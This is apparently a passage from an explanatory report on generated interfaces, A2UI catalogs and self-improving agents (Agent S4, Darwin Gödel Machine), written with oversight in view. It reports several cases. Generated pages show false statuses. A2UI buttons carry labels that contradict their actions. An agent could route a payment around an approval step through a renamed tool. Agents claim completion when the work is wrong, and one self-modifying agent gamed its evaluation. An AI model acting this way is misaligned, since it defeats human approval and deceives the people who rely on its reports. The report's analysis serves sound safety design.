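|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements checked per turn | 3.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Turns passed, all eight models | 55.5% | 47.6% | 25.0% | 42.7% |
| Tasks with all five turns passed, all eight models | 15.5% | 14.8% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Retention, all eight models | 71.1% | 68.7% | 52.4% | 66.5% |
| Turns passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 74.9% |
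| Tasks with all five turns passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3% | 86.8% | 68.6% | 83.6% |

Pages that used an outside system were the hardest to maintain, partly because the researchers checked about four times as many requirements per turn on them as on pages that only presented information. The share of passing turns on these pages fell with each revision, from 39.5% at the second turn to 18.5% at the third and 14.0% at the fourth.

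Retention can be low because the model broke something that worked, or because it kept everything that worked and failed only at the new request. Peng and colleagues examined 110 failed transitions for which they had enough evidence to tell which had happened. In 58 of them (52.7%), the new version had lost or damaged earlier behaviour, sometimes while also missing the new request. In the other 52, only the new request had failed.

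Losing earlier behaviour is the more worrying kind of failure for someone overseeing a system, because a user who has just asked for a new column will check for it but may not retest the warning that worked two requests ago. About a third of the turns that followed a pass failed. If the 110 cases are typical, about 18% of all turns that followed a pass broke something that had been working. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 would be closer to 9% if its failures split the same way.

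These numbers come from older models. The newest OpenAI model in the benchmark was GPT-5.5, while ChatGPT's Intelligent UI runs on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google found that better models make better pages, which suggests that current systems would score higher. The models in the test also had to rewrite all the code at every turn, and assembling a page from ready-made components may leave fewer chances to lose something. But the benchmark was easier than real use in one way, because its simulated outside systems never went offline, responded slowly or refused a login.

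### When the screen disagrees with the system

Some faults in a generated page are obvious. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 drew a chart whose labels ran together into an unreadable string, which the user can see and ask to have corrected. When a page looks right but shows something false, the user has no such visible sign of the error.

Peng and colleagues sorted 2,750 failed turns by their main cause. Poor organisation or unreadable content was the most common, with 859 cases. Three other causes involved a mismatch between the screen and what lay behind it:

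- In 586 cases, part of the page did not update after the user changed something.
- In 460, a visible control was not connected to anything.
- In 289, the page contradicted the outside system.

Together these make up almost half of the failures. Some of them would mislead a user only until the first click.

One convincing page of this kind simulated a drone. The user was supposed to adjust the gain, a number that sets how strongly the drone's controller corrects an error, and then test the drone in a gust of wind. The page had input boxes, a test button, pass and fail badges and a written diagnosis, and it got full marks for presentation. When the AI tester changed the gain from 2.20 to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the new value appeared on the screen each time, but every test gave exactly the same results, including a settling time of 10.00 seconds. A student using the page might conclude that gain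 hardly affects a drone.

In another task, a page for scheduling films at a festival was supposed to reserve slots in an outside system. It also got full marks for presentation, but it sent the system outdated or mismatched codes as proof that earlier steps were complete, so the system rejected every reservation. The tester tried different routes for 17 steps without success. The page was useless but not especially deceptive, since a user would soon notice that no reservation went through.

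The most dangerous version combines a control that fails with a screen that shows it worked. Suppose the invoice clerk asks for a page listing today's payments, and the agent generates one with a "hold" button beside each payment. The clerk presses the button next to the suspicious €8,000 invoice. The page turns the row amber and displays "On hold", then sends the request to the payment system, which rejects it because the page sent an expired code. If the page ignores the rejection, the row stays amber and the payment goes out that afternoon.

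This happens because the payment's status is recorded both in the page's memory, which controls what the clerk sees, and in the payment system, which determines what happens to the money. Programmers often update the page first so that it feels fast, and a well-written program then corrects the page if the request fails. A model that generates the code has to include that correction every time.

The clerk is worse off than the Strasbourg pilots, whose instruments could have revealed the error. The clerk does look at the page, but its label is false, so reading it more carefully would not help.

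One safeguard is to have the page read the payment's status from the payment system after every change and display only that status. The benchmark's instructions required this and told models not to fake results, but the models still produced the 289 pages that contradicted the outside system. Some tasks made the mistake easier by including tools that looked useful but were not authoritative, such as a saved copy of old data, a draft receipt and an optimistic status report. Real office software contains similar sources, so a model may read a status from the wrong place.

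Another result from the benchmark suggests that such faults are hard to find by looking. Peng and colleagues gave their AI evaluator 240 finished turns, then removed one type of evidence at a time. Human reviewers had judged half of the turns to be working and half broken, so guessing would have been right half the time. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Evidence available to the evaluator | Correct verdicts | Broken turns accepted (of 120) | Working turns rejected (of 120) |
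|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.5% | 16 | 14 |
| No screenshot | 78.3% | 26 | 26 |
| No source code | 67.5% | 40 | 38 |
| No list of what to check | 63.8% | 3 | 84 |
| No record of the page in use | 55.0% | 58 | 50 |

Removing the screenshot harmed the evaluator's performance least. Without a record of the tester using the page, the evaluator was barely better than chance and accepted 58 of the 120 broken turns, even though it still had the screenshot, the code and the system's logs. The benchmark did not measure whether people notice errors, so they may do better or worse than the evaluator. But someone who only looks at a generated page has less information than the evaluator had, since most users never see the code or the logs.

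People can learn more by using the page, as the tester did. Changing one number and seeing whether the result moves would have exposed the drone simulator within a minute. Trying the hold button would not be enough, because pressing it produces the expected message whether or not the payment stops. The clerk needs a second source that the agent did not generate, such as the bank's own list of pending payments. Bainbridge's advice to keep a permanent source for each important type of information applies here, even if the generated page is clearer and the clerk prefers it. Designers can also limit what a generated interface may change, as in Maru and A2UI, so that the model cannot alter a control like the hold button.

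## Maru and A2UI: two ways to limit what a generated interface may change

Suppose the invoice clerk asks the agent for today's payments every morning. On Monday the agent generates a table, and on Tuesday cards, with the details in a different order and the hold button in a different place. Maru, a research system from the South Korean university KAIST and its partners, tries to keep such screens consistent by recording how the user organises information and giving that record to the model before it generates the next screen. A2UI, an open-source project that Google released in December 2025, restricts the agent to parts that the application already contains.

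### How Maru carries choices over to the next screen

*Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from information architecture, the work of deciding how a website groups, orders and names its content. It derives four kinds of rule from 42 papers about how people organise what they find. Users can read, edit and delete these rules.

| Kind of rule | What it records | Example from an apartment search | One way to create it |
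|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Which items belong together | Listings grouped by neighbourhood | Drag a listing into another group |
| Hierarchy | What belongs under what | Price and commute time under each apartment | Add or remove a field |
| Order | What comes first | Distance from work ranks above price | Sort a list |
| Vocabulary | What a word means to this user | "Affordable" means under $1,800 a month | Define the word in a message |

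In the Maru paper's example, an imagined user, Max, asks for apartments in New York under $2,500. Maru returns a grid of cards and creates the first two rules itself, one that groups the apartments by neighbourhood and one that places each apartment under its neighbourhood. Max notices that Maru uses "affordable" inconsistently, and types that the word means under $1,800 and within 20 minutes of downtown. When Max asks which neighbourhoods to focus on, Maru draws a board with a column for each one. Max drags a Brooklyn apartment into a new column called "Strong Candidates", which updates the grouping rule. Max then opens a side panel and types an order of priorities: closeness to work, then whether pets are welcome, then parking.

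Finally, Max asks for a plan of Saturday's visits. Maru produces a timeline, a layout it has not used before in this search. The visits still follow Max's priorities and neighbourhoods, and "affordable" still has Max's meaning.

When Max drags a card, ordinary software moves it and updates the rule without using the language model, so the same gesture always has the same effect. The next generated screen is less predictable because the model picks the stored rules that seem relevant, chooses from 16 layouts such as a table, map or calendar, and fills in the content. The rules guide the model but aren't enforced, so it can miss one or apply one that doesn't fit. Maru used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model might choose better.

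The rules also leave the model free to change the layout. In tests of Maru, the layout changed between screens 45 times, and 29 of those changes clearly followed from a new rule. Sorting a list could lead to a quite different screen after the next request. Maru might keep the clerk's payments in the preferred order, but none of its four kinds of rule would keep the hold button in one place.

### Twelve people, with and without the rules

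Kim and colleagues tested Maru with 12 people who used language models daily or almost daily. Each person did two set tasks, one with Maru and the other with a version that had no rules. One task was to research graduate programmes or jobs, and the other was to plan a picnic for about 15 people. In a third session, they used Maru for a task of their own.

The version without rules still gave the model a plain log of all the user's actions, in a prompt of about the same length. The comparison therefore tested whether explicit rules work better than a log of the same history.

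Participants accepted or rejected each new screen according to whether it suited their needs. In the first half of a session, they accepted 74% of screens with Maru and 71% without the rules. In the second half, they accepted 61% with Maru and 33% without. The decline with Maru was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large decline.

With Maru, participants needed an average of 5.6 screens to reach a satisfactory one, compared with 7.8 without the rules. Nine of the twelve felt that Maru matched their preferences better. Without the rules, some people pasted their earlier requests into each new message. One complained that the system made a new calendar when asked to add activities to the existing one.

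These ratings measure how well a screen suited its user, not whether the information was correct or whether people noticed what had changed. One participant's comment does suggest better predictability, since this person had learned what the next screen would contain and why: "Because I asked to include safety, it now always includes it."

### Rules that outlived their purpose

Maru also sometimes applied rules from earlier topics where they didn't belong. One participant who moved on from PhD programmes to individual research labs rejected three screens in a row. Each used five or six rules from an earlier look at the cost of living, including a "Housing" group that was irrelevant to choosing a lab. In the picnic task, an "Off-campus" group from a search for venues appeared among the food suggestions. Participants rejected 23% of screens that used rules from another topic and 18% of those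 that used relevant ones, so stray rules often did little harm.

The number of active rules also grew, from an average of 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last. Maru never merged old rules or let them expire, and it added rules of its own with each screen without telling the user. Kim and colleagues report about 24 of these per screen, although their total of 454 for the whole study implies far fewer.

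The two participants with the most rules, 194 and 198, had the lowest approval rates, 33% and 50%. The extra rules may have made their screens worse. Or participants who disliked their screens may have kept adjusting them, adding a rule each time.

Kim and colleagues suggest tying each rule to the part of the task where it arose, and giving less weight to rules that the user no longer acts on. Both would shorten the list, but when a rule fades, the interface changes in a way the user may not see. Suppose the clerk has a rule that puts new bank details at the top of the screen. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the clerk seldom acts on the rule, and Maru might let it fade shortly before a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details. Layout preferences could safely expire, but a rule that the user deliberately typed should probably stay until the user removes it.

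### What an inspection panel can achieve

The idea behind Maru's panel is much older than generated interfaces. Since the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued for "scrutable" user models. A user model is what a system has recorded or inferred about a person, such as what they know or prefer. It is scrutable if that person can examine it, find out why it contains a particular entry, and correct it. Kay's um toolkit stored each entry with the evidence for it.

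As Kim and colleagues describe it, Maru's panel shows a rule's type, the items it covers and its values. A rule that hides bank details is puzzling by itself, but a note that the clerk removed the column in March to make room for due dates would help the clerk decide whether to keep the rule.

Participants hardly ever used the panel to change anything. Of the 838 rules that came from users' own actions, 639 came from handling items on the screen, 170 from typed requests and 29 (about 3%) from the panel. These figures count edits, so people may have read rules without changing them, but participants without design experience rarely opened the panel. They rated their control over how the output was organised at 3.25 out of 5 with Maru and 3.00 without the rules, a difference that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues note that people steered both versions mainly by typing and handling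 items on the screen.

Participants may have had little reason to look at the panel. When they gave explicit feedback on a rule that Maru had inferred, they accepted it in 88 of 94 cases, and a wrong rule about a picnic does little damage. The panel might still matter a great deal if a rule is badly wrong, so the study doesn't show that it is useless. But an employer can't assume that someone will find such a rule just because the panel exists. Reading 100 rules at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes.

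A harder problem is that people made rules without realising it. Several of the twelve participants found hierarchy difficult to understand, yet the group created 219 hierarchy rules, because adding or removing a field felt like adjusting the current view. Suppose the clerk removes the bank details column one afternoon to fit more payments on the screen. Maru would record a lasting preference, and later screens could leave the column out. When the fraudulent €8,000 invoice arrives, the clerk sees nothing unusual. The panel lists the rule, but the clerk does not know to look for it.

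Maru also shows newly detected rules as small labels in the chat. The system could use the chat to notify the clerk at the right moment that future payment screens will hide bank details, with a button to undo the change. To avoid annoying the clerk, it could show such messages only when a change affects information the clerk needs to check payments.

People may also want to change a screen without saying so. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people ready-made generated screens for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. When asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests. The largest group, 123 requests, concerned how a component behaved, such as letting the user enter a number and see the result.

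Participants gave several reasons for not asking unprompted. Polished screens looked finished, and seeing one design made others harder to imagine. Some feared the model would change more than they wanted. One was "afraid that it would not know where 'here' is" and would redesign everything. This fear was reasonable, given how often models broke working features in EvoGenUI-Bench.

The researchers had invited criticism, so many of the 332 requests may have been minor. Still, an agent should be wary of treating silence as approval. The paper proposes designing generated screens to prompt users to request changes, for example by starting as a rough sketch or marking places where an alternative is available. In a later test, 12 people found such prompts useful, but their responses varied more between people than between tasks.

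### How A2UI draws a screen

Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) starts from a security problem. The agent may run on another company's server, and an application that accepts its screens as program code has to guard against what that code might do. With A2UI, the agent sends only a description, and the application draws the screen from it. Google wanted these descriptions to be "safe like data, but expressive like code".

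The project's specification, A2UI (2025), describes how an agent builds an interface by sending messages. Version 1.0 is a release candidate, and the project recommends version 0.9.1 for finished products. One message creates a "surface", an area of the screen for the agent to fill. Another lists the components that go there, and a third supplies their data. In A2UI's restaurant booking example, one component is the text "Confirm", and another is a button that contains this text and triggers an action named "confirm_booking". Each component has its own identifier, so the agent can later replace one without sending the whole screen again.

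The agent can use only components from a catalog that the application supports. A2UI's *Glossary* describes the catalog as an "explicit allowlist". The basic catalog has 18 components, including text, buttons and sliders, and 14 functions for tasks such as formatting a date or checking an email address. The agent refers to a function by name, and the application runs its own code for it. The catalog can also limit when a function may run. For example, the function that opens a web link runs only in response to a user action, such as a click.

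A company can write its own catalog with components for its business, such as a flight selector. Google Cloud documents two catalogs for developers, one of which follows Google's Material Design style.

Software then checks the description against the catalog. It can reject an unknown component, a number where text should be, or a menu item outside a menu. The error goes back to the model, which can correct the description and try again.

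The application draws each component with its own version of that part, so a button looks like the program's other buttons. It can start drawing before the whole description arrives. When the user presses "Confirm", the application sends the agent the name of the action, the time, and any data the agent attached to the button, such as the chosen date.

### What the catalog guarantees and what it cannot

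If an application follows the A2UI specification, the agent cannot run its own code in the application or add a kind of control that the developers never built. In Google's generated pages, by contrast, the model writes the code behind each button. A2UI also limits the agent's drawing messages to the agent's own surfaces, so a firm could put the hold button in a fixed bar outside those surfaces, where the agent could not move or remove it.

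But the checks cover the form of a description, not its meaning. A button's label and its action are separate fields, so a button labelled "Hold payment" could release the money and still be valid. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) includes artificial examples of this kind, such as a "View invoice" button that deletes an account. The agent can also give a button a separate label that screen readers announce in place of the visible text, so a blind clerk and a sighted colleague could get different descriptions of the same button. Google says only that the catalog helps to "reduce the risk" of such attacks.

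A screen can also mislead even when every label is accurate. The agent could put a prominent "Approve all" button at the top and a plain "Hold" button below 40 rows of payments. Both buttons are approved components, and no check in the specification measures whether the clerk will see the "Hold" button in time.

False status messages also remain possible. The application keeps each surface's data in a local store, which the agent can update at any time. The specification calls this store the "single source of truth". The store keeps the parts of the screen consistent with one another, but if the agent writes a false "On hold" into it, the clerk's screen displays the false status.

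Checkboxes have a similar weakness. When the user ticks one, the application updates the local store but sends the agent nothing until the user triggers an action, usually by pressing a button. Suppose the agent draws a "Hold" checkbox beside each payment and a "Save" button at the bottom. If a clerk ticks the box for the €8,000 invoice but takes a phone call before pressing "Save", the box appears ticked even though the agent has received no instruction to hold the payment.

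Developers can prevent some of these faults by building larger components. They could register a "payment row" that always contains the amount, the bank details and a hold button, instead of letting the agent assemble these from text and buttons. The agent would supply only the payment's reference number. The row would read everything else from the payment system, and its button would send the hold request there directly.

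| Possible fault on the clerk's screen | With the basic catalog | With only the payment row |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of control that the developers never built | Prevented | Prevented |
| A "Hold" label on an action that releases the money | Possible | Prevented |
| A false "On hold" status | Possible | Prevented |
| Missing bank details | Possible | Prevented |
| A suspicious payment far down the list | Possible | Possible |
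| A suspicious payment missing from the list | Possible | Possible |

The second column assumes that the developers built the row correctly and that the agent has no general text and button components that it could use to imitate it. Without those components, a generated interface is much less useful, because the agent can't answer an unusual question with a new kind of screen. A firm might accept that loss for payments but allow the full catalog for reports that nobody acts on directly. A2UI makes this possible because developers can give the agent a smaller catalog for a particular task or user.

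The nesting rules control where a component may appear, but they don't force the agent to include it. In *When the agent draws the screen*, an opinion piece, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that before a company generates its first form, it should list the disclosures and confirmations that must always appear. Controls for stopping or reversing an action belong on the same list, and the application should add them itself.

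### Checking samples and keeping the original screen

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUIDE* that approved components can also add up to a screen that doesn't fit the rest of the product. Their tool, GUIDE, lets designers review sample screens that a system generates and correct them in the design program Figma. It uses the corrections to revise the model's instructions and a scoring model that rates how well later screens match the designer's intent. In a study with 12 practitioners, participants preferred the resulting designs to those from a system that had only examples and a written style guide.

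GUIDE partly restores the designer's review that generated pages usually lack. But the designer judges whether a screen matches the intended design, and a screen can match it perfectly while showing the wrong payment status. The designer also sees only a sample. If 2% of screens have a serious fault, the chance that 50 randomly chosen screens include none of them is

(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.36

so a designer who checked 50 would miss the problem entirely about a third of the time. Review of this kind works better for faults that appear on many screens than for rare ones.

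Another approach leaves the existing application unchanged and adds a generated layer on top. In *Interface Quilt* (Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent explores a program such as PowerPoint or Slack and records where its controls are. A second agent then writes a "patch", a new interface that covers or adds to part of the old one. While the patch is in use, the system keeps it synchronized with the program and turns each click on the patch into an action on the original controls. Qiu and colleagues demonstrated this in five programs. One patch drew on ephemeral adaptation, in which predicted menu items appear before the others.

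A patch preserves the layout the user has learned, as does copying a command instead of moving it. If a button on the patch seems to do nothing, the user can remove the patch and look at the program itself. Until then, the patch can still mislead by covering a warning or by showing an outdated value if it is out of sync with the program. The original screen is a useful check only for people who remember how to use it, and a clerk who has used a patch for a year may not.

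## Agent S4 and the Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that build their own tools

A2UI restricts what an agent can draw for a person, but not the tool interface the agent acts through. A poor tool interface slows an agent down and leads to mistakes, much as a badly arranged menu does for a person, so some researchers let agents build better tools for themselves. Agent S4, which a team at the company Simular presented in October 2026, develops such tools over many versions.

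### One bulk edit instead of 200 small ones

Suppose the invoice clerk asks the agent to postpone the due dates of 200 invoices in a spreadsheet by a week. An agent that works from screenshots has to find each cell, click it, type the new date and look at the screen again. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Agent S4, describes a better interface for this kind of job. It gives the agent the relevant rows as data, accepts one bulk edit and returns the changed values.

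The bulk edit saves time and removes many chances to slip. If the agent gets each cell right 99.5% of the time and never notices its mistakes, the chance that all 200 dates are right is

0.995^200 ≈ 0.37

A bulk edit can go wrong only once, but then it may put a wrong date in every row.

It also leaves the clerk with nothing to watch. If the agent edited one row at a time, the clerk could spot a wrong date in the third row and stop the agent before it changed the other 197. The bulk edit is over before anyone can react, and the log has one entry instead of 200. If that entry contains only the tool's name and the word "success", the clerk can't tell what changed.

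Few people would watch 200 edits closely, though, and a good report of the result can be more useful than the chance to watch. Suppose a filter in the spreadsheet hides 12 disputed invoices. An agent clicking on visible cells would leave those alone, but a careless bulk edit would change them too. If the tool reads the saved file and returns "212 rows changed", with the old and new date for each, the clerk has a reason to investigate and the information needed to undo the mistake. If the tool only repeated the agent's request, it would list 200 rows, and the clerk would have no sign of the mistake.

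Even a perfect report of a payment comes too late for the clerk to stop it. A payment tool could instead have two calls, one that returns the list of proposed payments and another that releases them after the clerk approves.

Agents can also bundle steps without a new tool. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without bundling. When limited to one tool call per turn, the model took an average of 190 turns per task. When allowed several, it averaged 482 calls in 103 turns, or nearly five calls before each look at the results, and completed slightly more tasks (20.6% against 18.5%). A supervisor who saw only what the agent saw between turns would have seen results about half as often, while the agent took more than twice as many actions.

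### What makes an interface work for an agent

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, used old software to find out which interface features help agents. They gave the same agent the same 255 tasks in four releases of each of six desktop programs. The agent called the programs' functions in code instead of clicking. With both models tested, the agent solved more tasks in the newest release of every program than in the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, success rose from 33% to 65% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 41% to 69% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

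From records of the agents' work, Wu and colleagues identified three properties:

- *Discoverability* is how easily an agent can find out, while working, which operations exist and how to call them.
- *Granularity* is how closely the operations match what users want to achieve. With good granularity, an agent needs fewer low-level calls.
- *Observability* is whether the agent can read the result at the same level at which it made the change.

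The first two improved in several programs, though unevenly. On QGIS tasks that a model solved in all four releases, Haiku needed about 30% fewer operations in the newest release but spent as many turns exploring as before. DeepSeek explored about 30% less but used slightly more operations. The newest release apparently helped Haiku mainly through granularity and DeepSeek mainly through discoverability. Giving the agents the official documentation was not a reliable substitute, since three of the four models tested with and without it did slightly worse with it.

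Observability remained poor in every release. For example, QGIS has a command that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that reads it back. Wu and colleagues found 581 attempts in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file was wrong. The agent had made some kind of check in 569 of these, and in 416 it had independently read back what it had made. An agent that can read the result can therefore still miss errors if it checks the wrong thing or misjudges what it reads.

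Still, taking that access away lowered the success rate considerably. Wu and colleagues built ANIS, a program that creates a new set of commands for an application. It tries each candidate command in the running application and keeps it only if the effect is still there after saving and reopening the file. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes something with one that reads it. With these commands, DeepSeek solved 72.3% of 368 tasks in eight programs, compared with 68.5% using the programs' own functions. It also used 73% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. When DeepSeek was told not to use the reading commands, its success rate fell to 60.3%. In the spreadsheet program Calc, it fell from 63.2% to 32.9%, but in three other programs it did not change.

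In one failure, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table in a 3D scene. It did not have the reading commands, so it rotated the chair by 180 degrees without knowing the starting angle. The command returned a success message, but the chair ended up 90 degrees off.

ANIS can also merge a sequence of commands into one if agents use it for the same purpose in at least three requests. It tests the merged command on a clean copy of the file. For example, it merged five QGIS steps into one command that creates a print layout and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title. If a step fails, the merged command stops there and returns that step's error, so the agent can tell where the problem is.

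Merging commands helped much less than adding reading commands did. It raised success from 72.3% to 74.5%, and on 110 tasks not used to create the merged commands, the agent solved 67 instead of 64. The developer of the invoice assistant could therefore give the agent good reading commands and leave "prepare payment" and "release payment" separate. The agent would probably perform almost as well, and the clerk would still have the hours between the two steps.

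### How Agent S4 develops its tools

Unlike ANIS, which tests commands one at a time, Agent S4 tests whole collections and develops the successful ones further. It uses the same small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two roles. The task agent does the computer work, and the meta-agent studies records of that work and writes tools for the task agent. The tools are Python programs, stored in a folder called the repository with notes on when and how to use them.

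For OSWorld 2.0, which the paper calls OSWorld V2, the process ran as follows:

1. The researchers supplied a starting repository of 15 simple functions, such as taking a screenshot or opening a browser tab. The task agent used it on 30 practice tasks, which other AI models had written, and on 16 validation tasks from the benchmark.
2. To choose a version to develop, the software drew two at random and took the one with the higher validation score.
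3. The meta-agent read the task agent's practice attempts with that version and wrote a new one. In a *mutation*, it added, revised or removed tools in one parent version. Every third time it performed a *crossover*, combining ideas from two parents.
4. The software froze the new version, ran the task agent with it on all 46 tasks, and added it to the collection whatever its score. Twice during the run, it barred the five weakest versions from becoming parents but kept them in the record.
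5. After 25 rounds, it chose the finalist that had completed the most validation tasks on average.

The meta-agent never saw the validation tasks or their scores. If it had, it might have written a tool that only filled in one particular form. The software selects parents by validation score, so a tool that helps only with the practice tasks gives its repository no advantage. But the score measures only how well the task agent did, so a tool that gives a person a clear account of its work doesn't raise the score unless the account also helps the agent.

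The scores were also noisy. When the software tested one version six times, that version completed between two and four of the 16 validation tasks each time, so luck played some part in which versions survived.

The winning repository had 118 functions and 6,883 lines of Python, up from 533 lines at the start. Its tools could edit LibreOffice documents, run code in a web page, extract text from PDFs and render video.

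### How much the tools helped

With the winning repository, the task agent completed 25.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, 4.7 times as many as the same model with a fixed interface of screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It also beat the 20.6% that the benchmark's developers measured for Claude Opus 4.8, which costs much more to run.

The 4.7 figure overstates the new tools' contribution because the fixed-interface agent also ran in a different harness, while Agent S4's harness let the model run code directly. Agashe and colleagues compared versions within the same harness on the 92 tasks not used to choose the repository. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

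| Model and repository | Tasks completed (of 92) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no repository | 15 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, starting repository | 17 | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, evolved repository | 22 | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, starting repository | 17.4% of 92, or 16 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, evolved repository | 18 | 19.6% |

With the evolved tools, the small model succeeded about one and a half times as often as it did with no repository. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not used to develop the tools, completed two more tasks with them, but that gain could easily be chance given the noise in the validation scores.

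Comparisons with other models depend on which score they use. Agent S4's 25.9% is a binary score, which counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead on the benchmark's partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work, with 54.8% against 48.1%. Agent S4 finished more tasks, but it earned only about 30% of the available credit on the ones it failed, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 on its own failed tasks, so a person completing them by hand would have had more left to do.

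Newer models have passed Agent S4's binary score of 25.9%. In early December 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.3% and Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%, with a second entry for Opus 5 at 31.4%. These runs allowed 500 steps per task, while Agent S4 had 300. The benchmark also has two releases that differ in tasks and grading, according to the tracking site Steel.dev, so small gaps mean little. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement isn't comparable to Agent S4's score because it is a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access.

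Cost is a stronger argument for the approach. Agent S4's model cost about $1.30 per task, against $72.40 for Opus 4.8. Developing the tools cost about $63 per round, or nearly $1,600 over 25 rounds. That adds less than $15 per task over the benchmark's 108 tasks, and would add far less per job for a firm that used the tools thousands of times.

### Work that no longer appears on the screen

One validation task was to cut a watermark off a video with the editing program Shotcut and export a small file. With the starting repository, the agent added a crop filter in Shotcut's window, typed the crop values repeatedly, and ran out of steps after 87 minutes without exporting anything. With an evolved repository, it wrote the edit directly into a project file and rendered the video in one call, without opening the window. It finished in less than half as many steps.

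Anyone watching the first attempt could have seen that the agent was stuck. In the second, the decisive work didn't appear in the editor, so a supervisor would have had to read the project file or watch the finished video. Watching the video is an easy way to check what matters here. Checking the result afterwards is less useful in another example, in which the agent had to upload documents to a mortgage portal. The fixed-interface agent clicked the same file more than 30 times without selecting it. With the evolved tools, the agent attached files to the form through the browser's developer connection and submitted the application soon afterwards. A person who wanted to check the documents before submission would have had only a few calls in which to do it.

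Some evolved tools do report the state they leave a program in. A tool for the calculator program KAlgebra enters a calculation and then checks that the program has stored the result. In one attempt, it reported that the variable *p* was missing, so the agent switched to the right tab and tried again. A supervisor reading the log could also have used that report.

Agashe and colleagues measured task success and cost, and sorted the evolved tools by the kind of software they operate. They did not test whether people can read the tools or predict what an agent will do with them. To test this, researchers could show people the log of a task done with either the starting tools or the evolved ones, with an error planted in some of the logs, and ask them what the agent had changed and what it would do next.

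### What keeps Agent S4's changes inspectable

Several features of the design would help someone check the tools. The meta-agent can change the repository but not the harness or the permissions the harness enforces. The software freezes each version before the task agent uses it, so the code in a reviewed version stays the same. Any temporary program the task agent writes disappears after the task. The record links every version to its parents, so a reviewer can trace a tool to the version that introduced it and return to an earlier version if the tool causes trouble.

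The lineage also makes review shorter. Reading all 6,883 lines would take about 23 hours at an assumed 300 lines an hour. But the winning version added only 20 functions to its immediate parent, so someone who had approved the parent could begin with those. A command that lists every function with a short description helps people as well as the agent. None of the winning version's ancestors removed a function it had inherited, so the old ways of working remained available, as with copied menu commands. As a result, the list grew to nearly eight times its original length.

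A fixed permission boundary protects people only if it is narrow, and in these experiments it was wide. The task agent had full access to the files, browser and applications on its machine. The meta-agent could edit a setup script that ran before each task and had access to the administrator password. This was reasonable on virtual machines that the researchers deleted after every task, but an office computer with access to the firm's bank account would need much tighter limits.

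Permissions also have to apply to what tools do, not just to their names. Agent S4's task agent runs the evolved tools through the harness's general code-execution facility. Suppose the invoice assistant worked this way and its harness required the clerk's approval before any call to a tool named "release payment". The agent could build a tool with another name that sent the bank the same instruction, without intending to avoid the approval step. The bank connection should reject any payment above €1,000 that lacks the clerk's approval, whichever tool sends it.

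Freezing the tools also has a limit, because it fixes what a given call does but not when the model makes it. Even a reviewer who knew all 118 functions thoroughly might be unable to predict which one the agent will use for the next task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Agent S4 uses separate programs to do the work and to edit the tools, whereas an earlier system had a single agent do both. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. They also borrowed from evolution the idea of keeping many variants.

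The first agent was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, the software chose an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. This produced a new agent, which went into the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Because testing was expensive, the software first tested each new agent on ten tasks and tested only the more promising ones on larger sets.

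After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The first agent had solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One improvement let the agent view a few lines and replace specific text instead of handling the whole file. Another had it attempt a problem several times and use a model to choose the best solution.

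The model itself stayed the same, so these gains came from the code around it. Much of that code also helped a different model. When the researchers switched the SWE-bench agents to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original design solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Self-editing also mattered, since progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent made all the changes.

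| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent S4 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the changes | The agent that does the tasks | A separate meta-agent |
| What can change | The agent's tools and the workflow around the model | Tools and notes on how to use them |
| What stays fixed | The model, the selection process and the sandbox | The models, the harness, its permissions and the selection process |
| What the record keeps | Every version that runs and can edit code | Every version, with links to its parents |

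Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the code changes and kept a full record so that they could trace a change or return to an earlier version. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complicated for people to understand and control. They also reported that one agent raised its score by gaming the evaluation instead of solving the problem.

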